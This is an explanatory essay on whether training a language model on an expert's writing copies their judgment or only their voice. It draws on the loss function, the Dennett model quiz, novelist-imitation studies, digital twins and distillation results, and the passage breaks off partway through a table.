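# Does imitating an expert's text reproduce their judgment or only their voice?

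## What it means to imitate an expert, and what could be copied

A language model is a program that computes, from the text so far, a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write, the program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model on a very large body of writing, adjusting it step by step so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. With further work, such a model can write in the manner of one person, and researchers have built imitations of novelists, survey respondents, finance chiefs and chess players. An imitation of an expert is mostly useful if it also makes the decisions the expert would make, or equally good ones, and a convincing manner is not evidence that it does either.

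### Ways to build an imitation

General training does not teach a model to imitate anyone in particular. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives the example of a freshly trained model that is asked "What is the capital of France?" and continues with more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually come in batches. Fine-tuning changes this by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which raises the probability of each token their writer wrote.

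*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o in this way to write like 30 living authors. Each training example paired a description of a passage's content with the passage itself, and the instruction asked for the author's style and voice. This kind of training is designed to teach voice, because the description already supplies what happens in the scene and the model has to learn only how the author would put it.

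A persona prompt needs no training. The user instructs an existing model to answer as a given kind of person or as a named individual, sometimes with a few samples of that person's writing. Even the voice can be hard to copy this way. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) showed that models of that year still struggled to reproduce the personal styles of everyday writers from samples, especially in informal text.

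A digital twin is a language model given detailed data about one real person and asked to answer as that person. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built twins of 710 people who had talked to strangers on recorded video calls. Each twin received a card with its owner's age, sex, education and self-rated personality, plus three excerpts of about 400 words from the owner's other calls.

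Fine-tuning a model on an expert's texts is a form of imitation learning, which means approximating an expert's behaviour from a record of it (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). In its simplest form, behavioral cloning, the record pairs each situation with the action the expert took. For text, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token.

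### Voice, known opinions and judgment

An editor might want to imitate a referee who has written a few hundred reports on journal submissions. The imitation could reproduce the referee's voice, including vocabulary, tone, sentence structure, and the habit of giving a compliment before bad news. It could reproduce opinions already on record, such as a dislike of small samples. Or it could reproduce the referee's judgment, meaning what the referee would conclude about a new paper and how good that conclusion would be.

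Repeating an expert's known opinions can look like judgment. A model can repeat a referee's view on small samples just by retaining some text, but deciding whether a particular sample is too small for a particular effect is a different task. A quiz on the referee's published views would not test whether the model can make that decision.

The evidence doesn't show that voice is consistently easier to imitate than content. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides resemblance to a person into what is said (consistent opinions, memory, reasoning) and how it is said (word choice, tone, syntax). The models tested did best on word choice and consistent opinions, and worst on tone and memory. The two kinds of resemblance are also hard to separate in practice. In the paper's social-media task, models had to pick a user's real reply out of four. The other three came from other users answering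 similar posts, so a model could pick correctly based on vocabulary as easily as on opinion.

An imitation that captures a person's manner is not much more likely to capture the substance of their thinking. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) compared people's explanations of their reactions to marketing material with the explanations their digital twins gave. It scored how well the reasons matched and, separately, how far apart person and twin were in reasoning style, on a scale from intuitive to analytical. The correlations between the match in reasons and the distance in style were −0.23, −0.15 and −0.25 across three kinds of material, so twins that reasoned more like their owners were only slightly more likely to give the same reasons.

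In a more direct experiment, Ye and colleagues had the twins of two people who had met in real life hold a simulated conversation, then compared the twins' ratings of how much they liked each other with the real people's ratings. They then made the twins talk more like their owners by training a small add-on to the model on the owners' speech and by adjusting the model's internal activity for each person. The added voice did not help in the test they had specified in advance, and in a later, exploratory round it lowered the correlation with real liking from 0.277 to 0.094. Part of the damage came from repetition, since twins with the speech-trained add-on repeated whole sentences in about 70% of calls, compared with 6% for the plain twin. The experiment therefore doesn't show what a really good imitation would do, but it is evidence against the idea that training a model on someone's speech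 also reproduces their judgment.

### Fidelity and competence

An imitation of an expert can be judged by its fidelity or its competence, and the two can differ when the expert makes mistakes. Fidelity is how closely the imitation's answers match the expert's, right or wrong. Competence is how good those answers are by an outside standard, regardless of whose they resemble. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes two analysts who recommend different forecasts from the same report because they weigh uncertainty differently. Both forecasts may meet professional standards, but a faithful imitation of one analyst would still have to reject the other's. Xu and colleagues also point out that a faithful prediction can reproduce the person's mistake.

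A model cannot copy the referee perfectly and also be more accurate. Suppose the referee reaches the right verdict on 80 papers out of 100. A perfectly faithful copy is right about the same 80 and wrong about the same 20. A model that gets 90 right must disagree with the referee on at least 10 papers, so its fidelity cannot exceed 90%. Whether fidelity or competence matters more depends on the purpose, such as predicting what a dead economist would have said about a new tax or diagnosing a patient's rash. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation learning does not generally aim to outperform the expert, and that flawed experts can pass on their errors.

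### The imitation loss

Fine-tuning on a person's texts minimises a single number, the imitation loss:

L = −(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | q, x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here q is the question, x_t is the t-th token of the expert's reply, T is the number of tokens in the reply, and p is the probability the model gave that token after seeing the question and the expert's earlier tokens. The sum runs over all T tokens, and the logarithm is natural, so the loss is measured in nats. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it probability 1, and 0.69 nats if the model gave it probability 0.5. Every token has the same weight, whether or not it states the expert's verdict.

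Practitioners often conclude from this that imitation can teach only style. Verma writes that fine-tuning teaches a model to "sound right", and describes a search agent that learned from demonstrations what searching looks like but not when a second search was worth doing.

In principle, imitating an expert's text can reproduce their judgment as well as their voice. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) explains why before criticising the method. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. A model with every one of those probabilities right therefore produces each whole answer exactly as often as the expert would. This includes the verdict, so if an expert referee would reject a certain kind of paper 70% of the time, a perfect imitator would too. The average loss reaches its minimum only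 when all the probabilities are right, so a model whose verdicts are still off has not reached that minimum.

The argument has three limits. First, it shows that a perfect imitator gives each verdict as often as the referee does, but not that they agree on any given occasion. If the referee's verdict on a paper is truly random, with a 70% chance of one outcome and a 30% chance of the other, the two will agree only 58% of the time when judging independently. Second, the argument covers only inputs like those in training. The loss is averaged over papers the referee reviewed, so it doesn't penalize anything the model does with kinds of paper the referee never saw. Third, the model has no access to what the referee knew from elsewhere, such as a conference talk or an afternoon spent checking the proof.

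Guaranteeing near-perfect imitation also takes many demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) bounds how far a model trained this way can be from the expert. The squared Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, is with high probability at most 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| the number of candidate models and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. Helpfully, the bound does not depend explicitly on the length of the answer. But a network with a billion 16-bit parameters has a log |Π| of about 11 billion, and the referee has written only a few hundred reports, so the bound is too large to guarantee anything. It describes the worst case, and real networks learn from far less data than it requires.

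Imperfect imitation matters more in practice. Suppose a referee's report is 400 tokens long, and one early token is the verdict, "reject". Learning the referee's style lowers the model's loss by an average of 0.2 nats per token, or 80 nats over the report. Learning the referee's judgment raises the probability of "reject" from 0.5 to 0.95, which lowers the loss by log(0.95/0.5), or about 0.64 nats. Learning the style therefore lowers the total loss about 125 times as much as learning the judgment. Averaged over the report, learning the judgment lowers the loss by only 0.0016 nats per token, so a developer who watches only the average could easily miss that the model still gives "reject" a probability of 0.5.

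Training still rewards the model for predicting the verdict. Once it has learned the style, it can reduce its loss by another 0.64 nats this way, which is a lot for a single token. But each report contains only one example of how the referee decides, alongside 400 of how the referee writes.

Learning to predict the reasons in a referee's report does little to train a model's choice of verdict. In training, the model predicts each token from the expert's real earlier tokens, a procedure called teacher forcing. When it predicts "the sample is too small", the word "reject" is already in its input, so it learns to justify a verdict it has been given. It probably also learns something about choosing a verdict, since learning to spot the flaws referees complain about is relevant to that choice.

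Bachmann and Nagarajan built a puzzle that isolates the effect. A graph has a centre with several arms, and the model must write out the route from the centre to a goal at the end of one arm. Only the first step is hard, because it requires knowing which arm leads to the goal. After that, the model can look up each node from the one before. They trained models on 200,000 such graphs until the models fit the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models chose the right arm about as often as random guessing would. Given a random first step, nearly all of them followed that arm to its end. When the researchers had the models write the route backwards, so that no step required foresight, even small models trained from scratch solved the task. The models could therefore learn the task, but the order in which training revealed the answer had prevented it. These were small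 models on an artificial task, and an expert who sets out the reasoning before the verdict gives a model much more to learn from, though many expert texts leave that reasoning out.

### When closeness guarantees the same verdicts

There is a precise sense in which a close enough copy must get the verdicts right. The KL divergence from the expert to the model is the extra loss, summed over a whole answer, that the model incurs beyond the expert's own unpredictability. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that expert and model give to any one event, and "the report recommends rejection" is an event. Pinsker's inequality connects them:

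total variation ≤ √(KL/2)

*A Framework for Improving the Reliability of Black-box Variational Inference* (2022), a work on statistical approximation, uses the same inequality to bound the error in the probability that a quantity falls in a given range. The inequality also applies to the probability of a verdict. If the divergence is 0.01 nats per answer, the imitator's probability of giving a verdict differs from the expert's by at most √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. An imitator of a referee who rejects 60% of a certain kind of paper would then reject between 53% and 67% of them.

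A divergence of 0.05 nats per token adds up to 20 nats over 400 tokens, which makes the bound √10, or about 3.2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out. The bound already reaches 1 at 2 nats per answer, or 0.005 per token. The 7-point guarantee for a report of this length would require a divergence of at most 0.000025 nats per token.

Even when the guarantee is empty, the model may still agree with the expert, since all 20 nats might come from differences in phrasing. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that whole-answer divergence grew in proportion to answer length, while the models' chance of producing a correct answer within several attempts held up. They also point out that divergence generally can't be estimated without the true probabilities, and nobody knows how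 likely the referee was to write a particular report. So for a human expert, we can assume the divergence is as low as 0.01 nats, but we can't measure it.

When an imitator can't copy an expert exactly, the closest copy it can make may be a bad one. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog, imagines a person who stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and otherwise knocks the pile over. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them but can fail just as the person does. The divergence from the robot to the person is 3 nats if the robot always fails and infinite if it always stacks slowly, because the person sometimes fails but never takes ten seconds. The imitation loss measures divergence in the other direction, which is infinite for both robots because neither ever stacks the blocks in three seconds. Neither measure favors the slow, successful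 robot, which is the one people would want.

### What a fair test needs

The loss can't be used to tell whether a model has copied an expert's judgment or only their voice, so the model's verdicts have to be compared directly with the expert's on new questions. Ye and colleagues set aside 355 calls, with no person appearing in more than one, and excluded them from all the material used to build the twins. Otherwise, a twin can score well by repeating what its owner has already said.

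The comparison also needs the real person's answers, because a twin can match group results without matching the individual. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports a framing experiment, which tests whether people choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The twins closely reproduced the average human effect, but once the researchers removed the average for each wording, the correlation between people and their own twins was near zero. In another experiment in the same benchmark, the twins were most informative about individuals, but their average effect pointed in the wrong direction. For professional judgment, Xu and colleagues add that the person should decide from information comparable to the twin's, and that evaluators should report agreement with the person separately from the quality of the work.

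An imitation should also be compared with a baseline that uses no information about the person. If referees at the journal reject 80% of papers and this referee is typical, a program that always prints "reject" agrees with the referee 80% of the time. An imitation has to beat that, or the average of other people's answers to the same question, to show that it captures anything about the individual. Another useful check is to give the twin someone else's data. When Ye and colleagues told twins their owners' average past rating, the twins' new ratings correlated with their owners' at 0.284. When the twins got a stranger's history instead, the correlation fell to 0.005. The twins had anchored on whatever number they were given. A simple statistical formula that combined the owner's history with the rating of a twin that had not seen that history did at least as well as the twins given their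 owners' history, with a correlation of 0.301.

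## Models trained on a writer's collected works

### A model of Daniel Dennett

Daniel Dennett was an American philosopher who wrote for more than fifty years about consciousness, free will and whether machines can have beliefs. In March 2022, with his permission, a team fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. The team trained the model on the full set of texts, about three million tokens, four times. Few experts leave that much writing. A referee with 300 reports of 400 tokens each would supply 120,000 tokens, or 4% as much.

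Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested whether people could tell the model's answers from Dennett's. The team asked Dennett ten questions on subjects such as God, free will and animal pain, and he answered each in a short paragraph. They then gave the model the same questions, written as an interview that stopped just before Dennett's answer.

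The team selected the machine answers mechanically, without judging their quality, as Eric Schwitzgebel described on his blog in *Results* (2022). They cut each answer at the first full stop after it came within five words of the length of Dennett's reply. They threw out answers that were too short or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", which removed about a third, and kept the first four that remained for each question.

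Participants saw Dennett's answer alongside the four machine answers and guessed which was his, so random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The team recruited 25 experts on Dennett's work and predicted that they would get at least 80% right. They got 51%. No expert identified all ten answers, and only one identified nine. The 302 readers of Schwitzgebel's blog who took the quiz got 48%, but 57% of them reported a graduate degree in philosophy. Another 98 people with college degrees, recruited online, answered five questions each and got 1.2 right on average, compared with the 1 expected from guessing.

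Experts chose Dennett's own answer 51% of the time, but this figure makes the model look better than it was, because each question came with four machine answers that could mislead them. They chose any particular machine answer only about 12% of the time on average. They also rated every answer from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like"), and gave Dennett's answers an average of 3.5 and the machine's 2.3.

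### Where the model was right and wrong about Dennett

The hardest question for the experts was whether anyone could ever build a robot that has beliefs. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they can't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby". Five of the 25 experts picked Dennett's answer. Eleven picked a machine-generated answer that "some of the robots we've built already do", with a reference to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and eight picked another machine-generated answer.

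The experts had good reasons, since Dennett had argued in the 1970s and 1980s that something has beliefs just if people can predict its behavior by assuming that it has beliefs and acts rationally. He explicitly counted chess computers, and he liked to mention Brooks's robots. In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) later concluded that the model's answer was arguably truer to Dennett's writings than Dennett's own answer. Dennett had become much more skeptical about AI by the end of his career, but those views fill a small part of the corpus, and training favors whichever position takes up more pages.

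It isn't clear how much Dennett's view had changed. According to *Results*, he told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added another sentence, because he still regarded chess computers as very limited agents with beliefs about where the pieces are. If so, the quiz counted a view that Dennett partly held as an error.

On free will, 11 of the 25 experts preferred a machine answer that began by separating different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained. This is a standard move for compatibilists, who think free will can exist even if physical causes determine everything we do, and Dennett was a prominent one. His real answer argued that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them already has a kind of freedom they would hate to lose. If you lost it, he joked, "We'd have to institutionalize you." One blog reader thought Dennett's abrupt endings looked like computer glitches,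 while another had used them to pick the right answers.

On these two questions, the model got Dennett's views roughly right but missed his wit. Schwitzgebel judged in 2025 that it had captured the content better than the style, the opposite of what we would expect if imitation copied only voice. But Dennett had published on both subjects for decades, so a model could do well by repeating his published opinions.

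The machine answers also contradict each other. In one, robots with beliefs already exist. In another, the speaker doesn't know "that anybody is working on this project". One free-will answer is a plain yes, while another mentions "what I call the illusion of free will". A person with a settled view would not give such conflicting answers to the same question. The inconsistency could not count against the model in the quiz, because an expert needed to find only one of the four answers convincing.

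Some answers failed in simpler ways. In one, the model wrote that Dennett was "working on a book entitled Freedom Evolves, which will appear next year". The book came out in 2003. The sentence, or one like it, was probably true when Dennett wrote it, but the model gave it as an answer two decades later.

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, the experts gave their two lowest ratings to a machine answer about consciousness and one about animal suffering. Both answers averaged 1.20, so at least 20 of the 25 experts must have chosen "not at all like what Dennett might say" for each. A shortage of text can't explain the failure on consciousness, which was one of the main subjects of Dennett's career.

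Dennett read the answers too, and he could compare them with his own views. He told Vice (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*) that most were "pretty good" but that a few were nonsense or got nothing about his views and arguments right. He said a few of the best contained something he "would sign on to without further ado". His assessment is better evidence of fidelity than the guessing scores, although he didn't give a count, and agreeing with a sentence is easier than writing it independently.

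### Why a guessing quiz doesn't measure reasoning

A quiz that asks which answer Dennett wrote rewards the most typical answer, which can still be badly argued or out of date. A new argument that Dennett would have accepted after an hour's thought might do badly, as his own answer on robots did. Experts who chose the robot answer about Brooks were making a sensible inference from Dennett's books, but their choice doesn't show whether the answer was correct or came from good reasoning.

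The answers were also too short to contain much reasoning. Dennett's reply about robots is 49 words long, and nobody could ask a follow-up question. Schwitzgebel stressed that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell through conversation whether the other party is a machine. He had no doubt that experts would have identified the model in a longer exchange.

The quiz also had no baseline, because all 40 machine answers came from the fine-tuned model. GPT-3's general training data very probably included Dennett's ideas, and the prompt contained his name, so some of the resemblance might have been there before fine-tuning. The team would have needed answers from the original GPT-3 to find out what the three million tokens added.

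Dennett changed his mind, so even a better quiz would have to specify which of his views the model should match. Bhavya Sharma, a student of Schwitzgebel's who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz, argues that the more faithful such a replica is, the less novel its answers can be. Sharma means faithful to the existing texts, so a perfectly faithful replica could only quote them. A replica that stays close to the texts may not match a person who has changed their mind since writing them. Schwitzgebel agrees that a developer could give recent writings more weight, although relying too heavily on a small set of texts can make a model unstable. This would also help only with changes of mind that the writer had already published. The philosopher Aaron Zimmerman suggested that Dennett had changed his view by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same.

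### Models of novelists

Voice is a large part of a novelist's work, so a model that learned only voice would still have learned something valuable. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested how well models can learn it. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson, and paid 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programs in creative writing to imitate these authors in passages of up to 450 words.

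Three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages and descriptions of the author's style and the new passage's content. In a second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving out the passage that the writers and models had to recreate.

The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. They chose which passage was better written and, with the author's original in front of them, which was closer to its style. The table shows how often they chose the machine passage. The percentages for prompting are calculated from the paper's odds ratios.

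| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

When MFA writers judged the style of fine-tuned models, they chose the machine a little under three times as often as the human, even though the odds ratio is 8.16. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the machine (0.74/0.26) by the odds of choosing the human (0.26/0.74). This is the same as squaring the first figure, which gives about 8.1.

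A separate paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, reports higher percentages for what appears to be the same set of expert judgments. The number of writers, the number of passages and the statistics on expert agreement all match, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The percentages are higher because this paper counts each pair of passages as a win for whichever side got at least two of three expert votes, which enlarges a lead. For example, if each of three experts independently prefers the human passage 73% of the time, it wins the majority about 82% of the time. For quality, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, and the machine passage in 62.2% after fine-tuning. For style, they preferred the human passage in 72.0% of pairs with prompting alone, and the machine passage in 81.1% after fine-tuning.

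The second paper has its own panel of 131 lay judges and adds interviews with 21 of the writers, who learned that they had often preferred a machine's work. One wondered about having chosen "the easier as opposed to the more unique". The quality scores therefore call for some caution, since judges can prefer a smooth passage to a more original one. The style scores are harder to dismiss on these grounds, because the judges had the original to compare with.

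Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing the models' own habits. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, high detector scores went with a strong preference for the human writing among MFA writers, and clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect. After fine-tuning, clichés accounted for almost none of it. Models trained on larger bodies of work also did no better than those trained on smaller ones. If the main benefit came from learning finer details of an author, you might expect more text to help.

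### What the novelists had already decided

The experiment tests very little of an author's judgment, because the instructions included the content. For a passage from Ottessa Moshfegh's novel *My Year of Rest and Relaxation*, the instructions already contained Moshfegh's decisions to have the narrator repeatedly watch footage of the September 11 attacks and admire the beauty and courage of a woman who leaps from the North Tower.

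*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* prints two imitations of Marilynne Robinson side by side, one by a human writer and one by a fine-tuned model. Both include a longed-for berry, an absent Sylvie and a statue of a woman in the woods who is unlike Lot's wife, but they express this material differently. The human writer's narrator is chatty and admits to not knowing how to explain the feeling, while the model's version opens with "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing."

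The paper reasonably replies that in literary prose, effects like Robinson's come from judgment exercised sentence by sentence, and that no prompt can specify them. Choosing when to hold back an image or where to end a sentence is certainly a decision, and the fine-tuned models made many such decisions well enough to persuade trained readers. A novelist's voice therefore includes some of their judgment, but not all of it. The experiment shows success in phrasing and rhythm, but it doesn't test plot, structure or character development, which the paper acknowledges a short passage can't show.

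The researchers also chose not to compare the machine passages with the authors' own, because judges might have read the originals or found them online. A win for the machine therefore means that it came closer to Robinson than a talented young writer did in a few hundred words, not that readers would mistake it for Robinson. For each of the 30 authors, the fine-tuned result rests on a single machine passage, which the researchers paired with three human ones.

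### Imitating ordinary writers from a few samples

Models in these studies needed many tokens to reproduce an author's voice. Fine-tuning on an author used on average 583 times as many tokens as prompting, and prompting alone, even with 20 samples, produced passages that MFA writers mostly rejected.

Most people who want a model to write like them have only a few samples to offer. *Catch Me If You Can?* tested that situation with 400 people who had written news articles, emails, forum posts or blogs. Six models were each given five samples of a person's writing and asked to write another of that person's texts from a summary. Programs trained to decide whether two texts have the same author then compared each result with the original. These programs were right about 91% of the time on human-written blogs, but accepted the models' blog posts as the person's own only 17% to 21% of the time.

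For news and email, the same score was about 95% to 97%. Models given only the summary, with no writing samples, already scored 93% to 94% on news and about 85% on email, so most of the score did not come from imitation. News articles follow a house style that any model can reproduce, and each reporter tends to cover the same subjects, so a text with the right content looks as if the right person wrote it.

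Giving the models ten samples instead of two hardly helped. Choosing samples on the same subject as the new text lowered scores, with the average blog score falling from 19% to 10% in a smaller follow-up test. The researchers suggest that a narrow set of samples leaves out much of the variety that makes a style recognizable.

The study excluded fine-tuning because ordinary users rarely have enough text for it. Its results therefore don't conflict with those for novelists, since a model can learn a voice well from an author's complete works and poorly from five blog posts. The tested models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are also well behind those of late 2026, which may need fewer samples.

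### Later attempts to test substance

Training on a body of writing can change a model's language without giving it the beliefs expressed in that writing. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a model trained on general text and then fine-tuned on geocentric astronomy, which puts a motionless Earth at the center of the universe. Geocentric statements made up 3.3% of the model's output before fine-tuning and 1.9% afterwards. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had mainly altered its style. However, the model was more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 and its writing was unstable, so this is weak evidence about the models people use to imitate experts.

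People who consult an AI version of a dead expert may want more than the expert's old opinions. *His Name, Their Judgment* (2026) analyzes public comments on AI versions of a deceased advisor named Zhang. One developer fine-tuned a model on transcripts, while another wrote out reusable rules and questions for making judgments. Commenters distinguished between preserving Zhang's earlier conclusions and preserving his way of reaching new ones. They also noted that someone else would have to supply current knowledge, which would make it unclear whose judgment the advice represents.

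In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) extracted recurring ways of reasoning from the publications of two scholars of cultural heritage, about 1,700 pages for one of them. They turned these into detailed instructions for a general model, without fine-tuning it. Three senior academics then assessed the two bots on work that calls for judgment, including peer review and the supervision of doctoral students. In every report on those two tasks, the assessors judged that the bots had met the standard. Overall, they placed both bots at or above the level of Senior Lecturer in Australia, roughly equivalent to a tenured Associate Professor in the United States.

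These ratings measure competence. Measuring fidelity would have required asking the two scholars to review the same papers and comparing the verdicts. A strong general model can also write a good referee report without any scholar's books, so a high mark doesn't show that the books contributed. Deng and Liu's better evidence is that the bots differed in ways that fit their sources. Assessors praised one for enforcing the boundaries of concepts and the other for turning ideas into research designs. Each bot also kept its main commitments when the researchers had the two debate and then reversed who spoke first. But a bot could show both patterns by sticking to its scholar's favorite themes and still reach a different verdict than the scholar would on a particular thesis.

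Kassis (2026) separated these possibilities more carefully using mimeo, a program that gathers a named person's public work and compiles it into a file for an AI agent to read before it starts a task. Kassis compared the files for four experts with no file, a one-line persona prompt, and a profile that a model had written from memory.

The files improved access to what the experts had said. Agents with a mimeo file answered all 20 questions about obscure passages, while agents without access to the sources answered at most 10. Kassis wrote the questions from the same material as the files, however, so the perfect score was largely to be expected. An ordinary keyword search of the sources, which is a fairer comparison, scored 15 to 17. Personas written without sources also misstated the expert's documented position in 1 to 4 of the 20 answers, while an agent with no persona never did.

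The files also made the experts recognizable, but mostly on short, open questions, where there was little to decide. Four AI judges tried to identify which of the four experts an answer was imitating, and guessing would be right 25% of the time. The judges identified the mimeo versions 63% to 92% of the time on those questions, but only 25% to 31% of the time on engineering tasks with plenty of material to work through.

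Kassis gave the judges pairs of answers, one based on the expert's real work and the other on a model's stereotype of the person, and asked which sounded more like the expert. Two judges preferred the stereotype-based answers, and the other two had no clear preference. The Dennett experts had faced a similar choice on a question about robots, and most chose an answer that fitted his reputation.

The test of judgment was inconclusive. Agents found 94% to 97% of the problems that Kassis had planted in the engineering tasks, whichever file they had. They also scored 94% to 100% on 16 new situations that called for the experts' principles. Agents with no file did just as well, so an expert's file could hardly have improved the results. On these questions, a capable model already gave the recommendation that the expert's principles supported, so its agreement with the expert couldn't show whether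 it had learned anything from the expert.

Kassis proposes testing the model on decisions where the expert's documented view differs from what the model would recommend by default. If the expert is available, researchers could also compare what the expert and the agent each identify in a new case and when each stops looking. Xu and colleagues suggest also comparing the full imitation with an agent given the person's preferences but no other information about how they decide. If the full imitation does no better than that agent on new cases, it has learned the expert's preferences but not how the expert weighs evidence.

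## Models trained on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a model called the student learns from the outputs of another model, the teacher, which serves as the expert. Researchers can ask the teacher as many questions as they like and grade both models on the same tests, so they can measure style and accuracy separately.

### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned freely available models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and reported that the new models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers estimated that their model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) that such models had mostly learned ChatGPT's style.

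"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" describes models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. People had posted these answers online, including in about 50,000 conversations on a sharing website. Crowd workers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the imitations' answers as equal or better.

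Results were very different on tests with fixed answers. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before training on the ChatGPT mix and 15 afterwards, while ChatGPT scored 31. The conversational style of the training text may explain some of that drop, because the test counts only exact matches with a reference answer. But the training did not improve coding or general knowledge either.

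The style measurements explain why the crowd workers were impressed. Before training, the model produced a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT had. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked the same questions again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the trained model gave a completely wrong explanation of a machine-learning algorithm, using the same structure of overview, list and summary as ChatGPT.

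More imitation data hardly changed the ratings or the test scores, but starting from a larger model improved both. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from general training, and that modest fine-tuning only teaches it to use that knowledge. On this view, imitating a better-informed teacher can do harm. If the teacher's answer depends on a fact the student never learned, the student has no basis for giving that answer, so training on it may teach the student to guess confidently.

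Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the format of the test. Training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20 to 27, which closed most of the gap to ChatGPT. The model may have learned some new facts, but it probably also learned to give a brief best guess from what it already knew.

Imitation models trained on the broad mix also became less toxic because they learned from ChatGPT to decline some requests. The paper classifies this as style, but deciding when to refuse is closer to judgment than using lists is, so even the 2023 models copied a little more than ChatGPT's phrasing.

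### Copying long reasoning

The online conversations contained ChatGPT's answers but little of the work needed to reach them. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, write out long attempts at a problem before they answer, including checks and abandoned approaches. DeepSeek trained one such model, R1, largely by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the company then fine-tuned smaller models on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without giving those models any reinforcement learning.

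DeepSeek also ran reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps directly on one of the smaller models, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. This lets us compare learning from a teacher's text with learning from rewards in models of the same size. The tests cover competition mathematics (MATH-500 and AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

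| Test | 32B model, reinforcement learning | 32B model, distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model won on every test, and its AIME score came within about 7 points of its teacher's. A confident tone can't explain this, because AIME answers are numbers marked right or wrong. But imitation had an advantage, since the distilled model benefited from reinforcement learning done on a far larger model. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond existing abilities may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

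The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, a much larger model that doesn't write long reasoning. But it scored 33.8% on the science questions, where GPT-4o got 49.9%, and did about half as well as GPT-4o at programming. It had learned a way to work through competition problems but not the broader knowledge that the science test requires, which fits the 2023 results.

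These scores measure competence, not fidelity, because they don't show whether a student makes the same mistakes as R1.

### Which features of the reasoning matter

Distilled models pick up their teacher's voice. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that words such as "wait" and "maybe" were common in one distilled model's solutions and almost absent from those of a model trained only by reinforcement learning, although both wrote a similar amount of mathematics. Those words might help the distilled model reconsider a mistake, or they might be a verbal habit with no effect on the answer.

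Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested this by damaging the training text. They started with 4,618 correct solutions from QwQ, an Alibaba reasoning model, and made altered copies of the set. In some copies they changed the content of individual steps, and in others they changed which steps appeared or their order. They then trained the same 32-billion-parameter student model on each copy and averaged its scores on four mathematics tests.

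| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (original student) | 56.7% |
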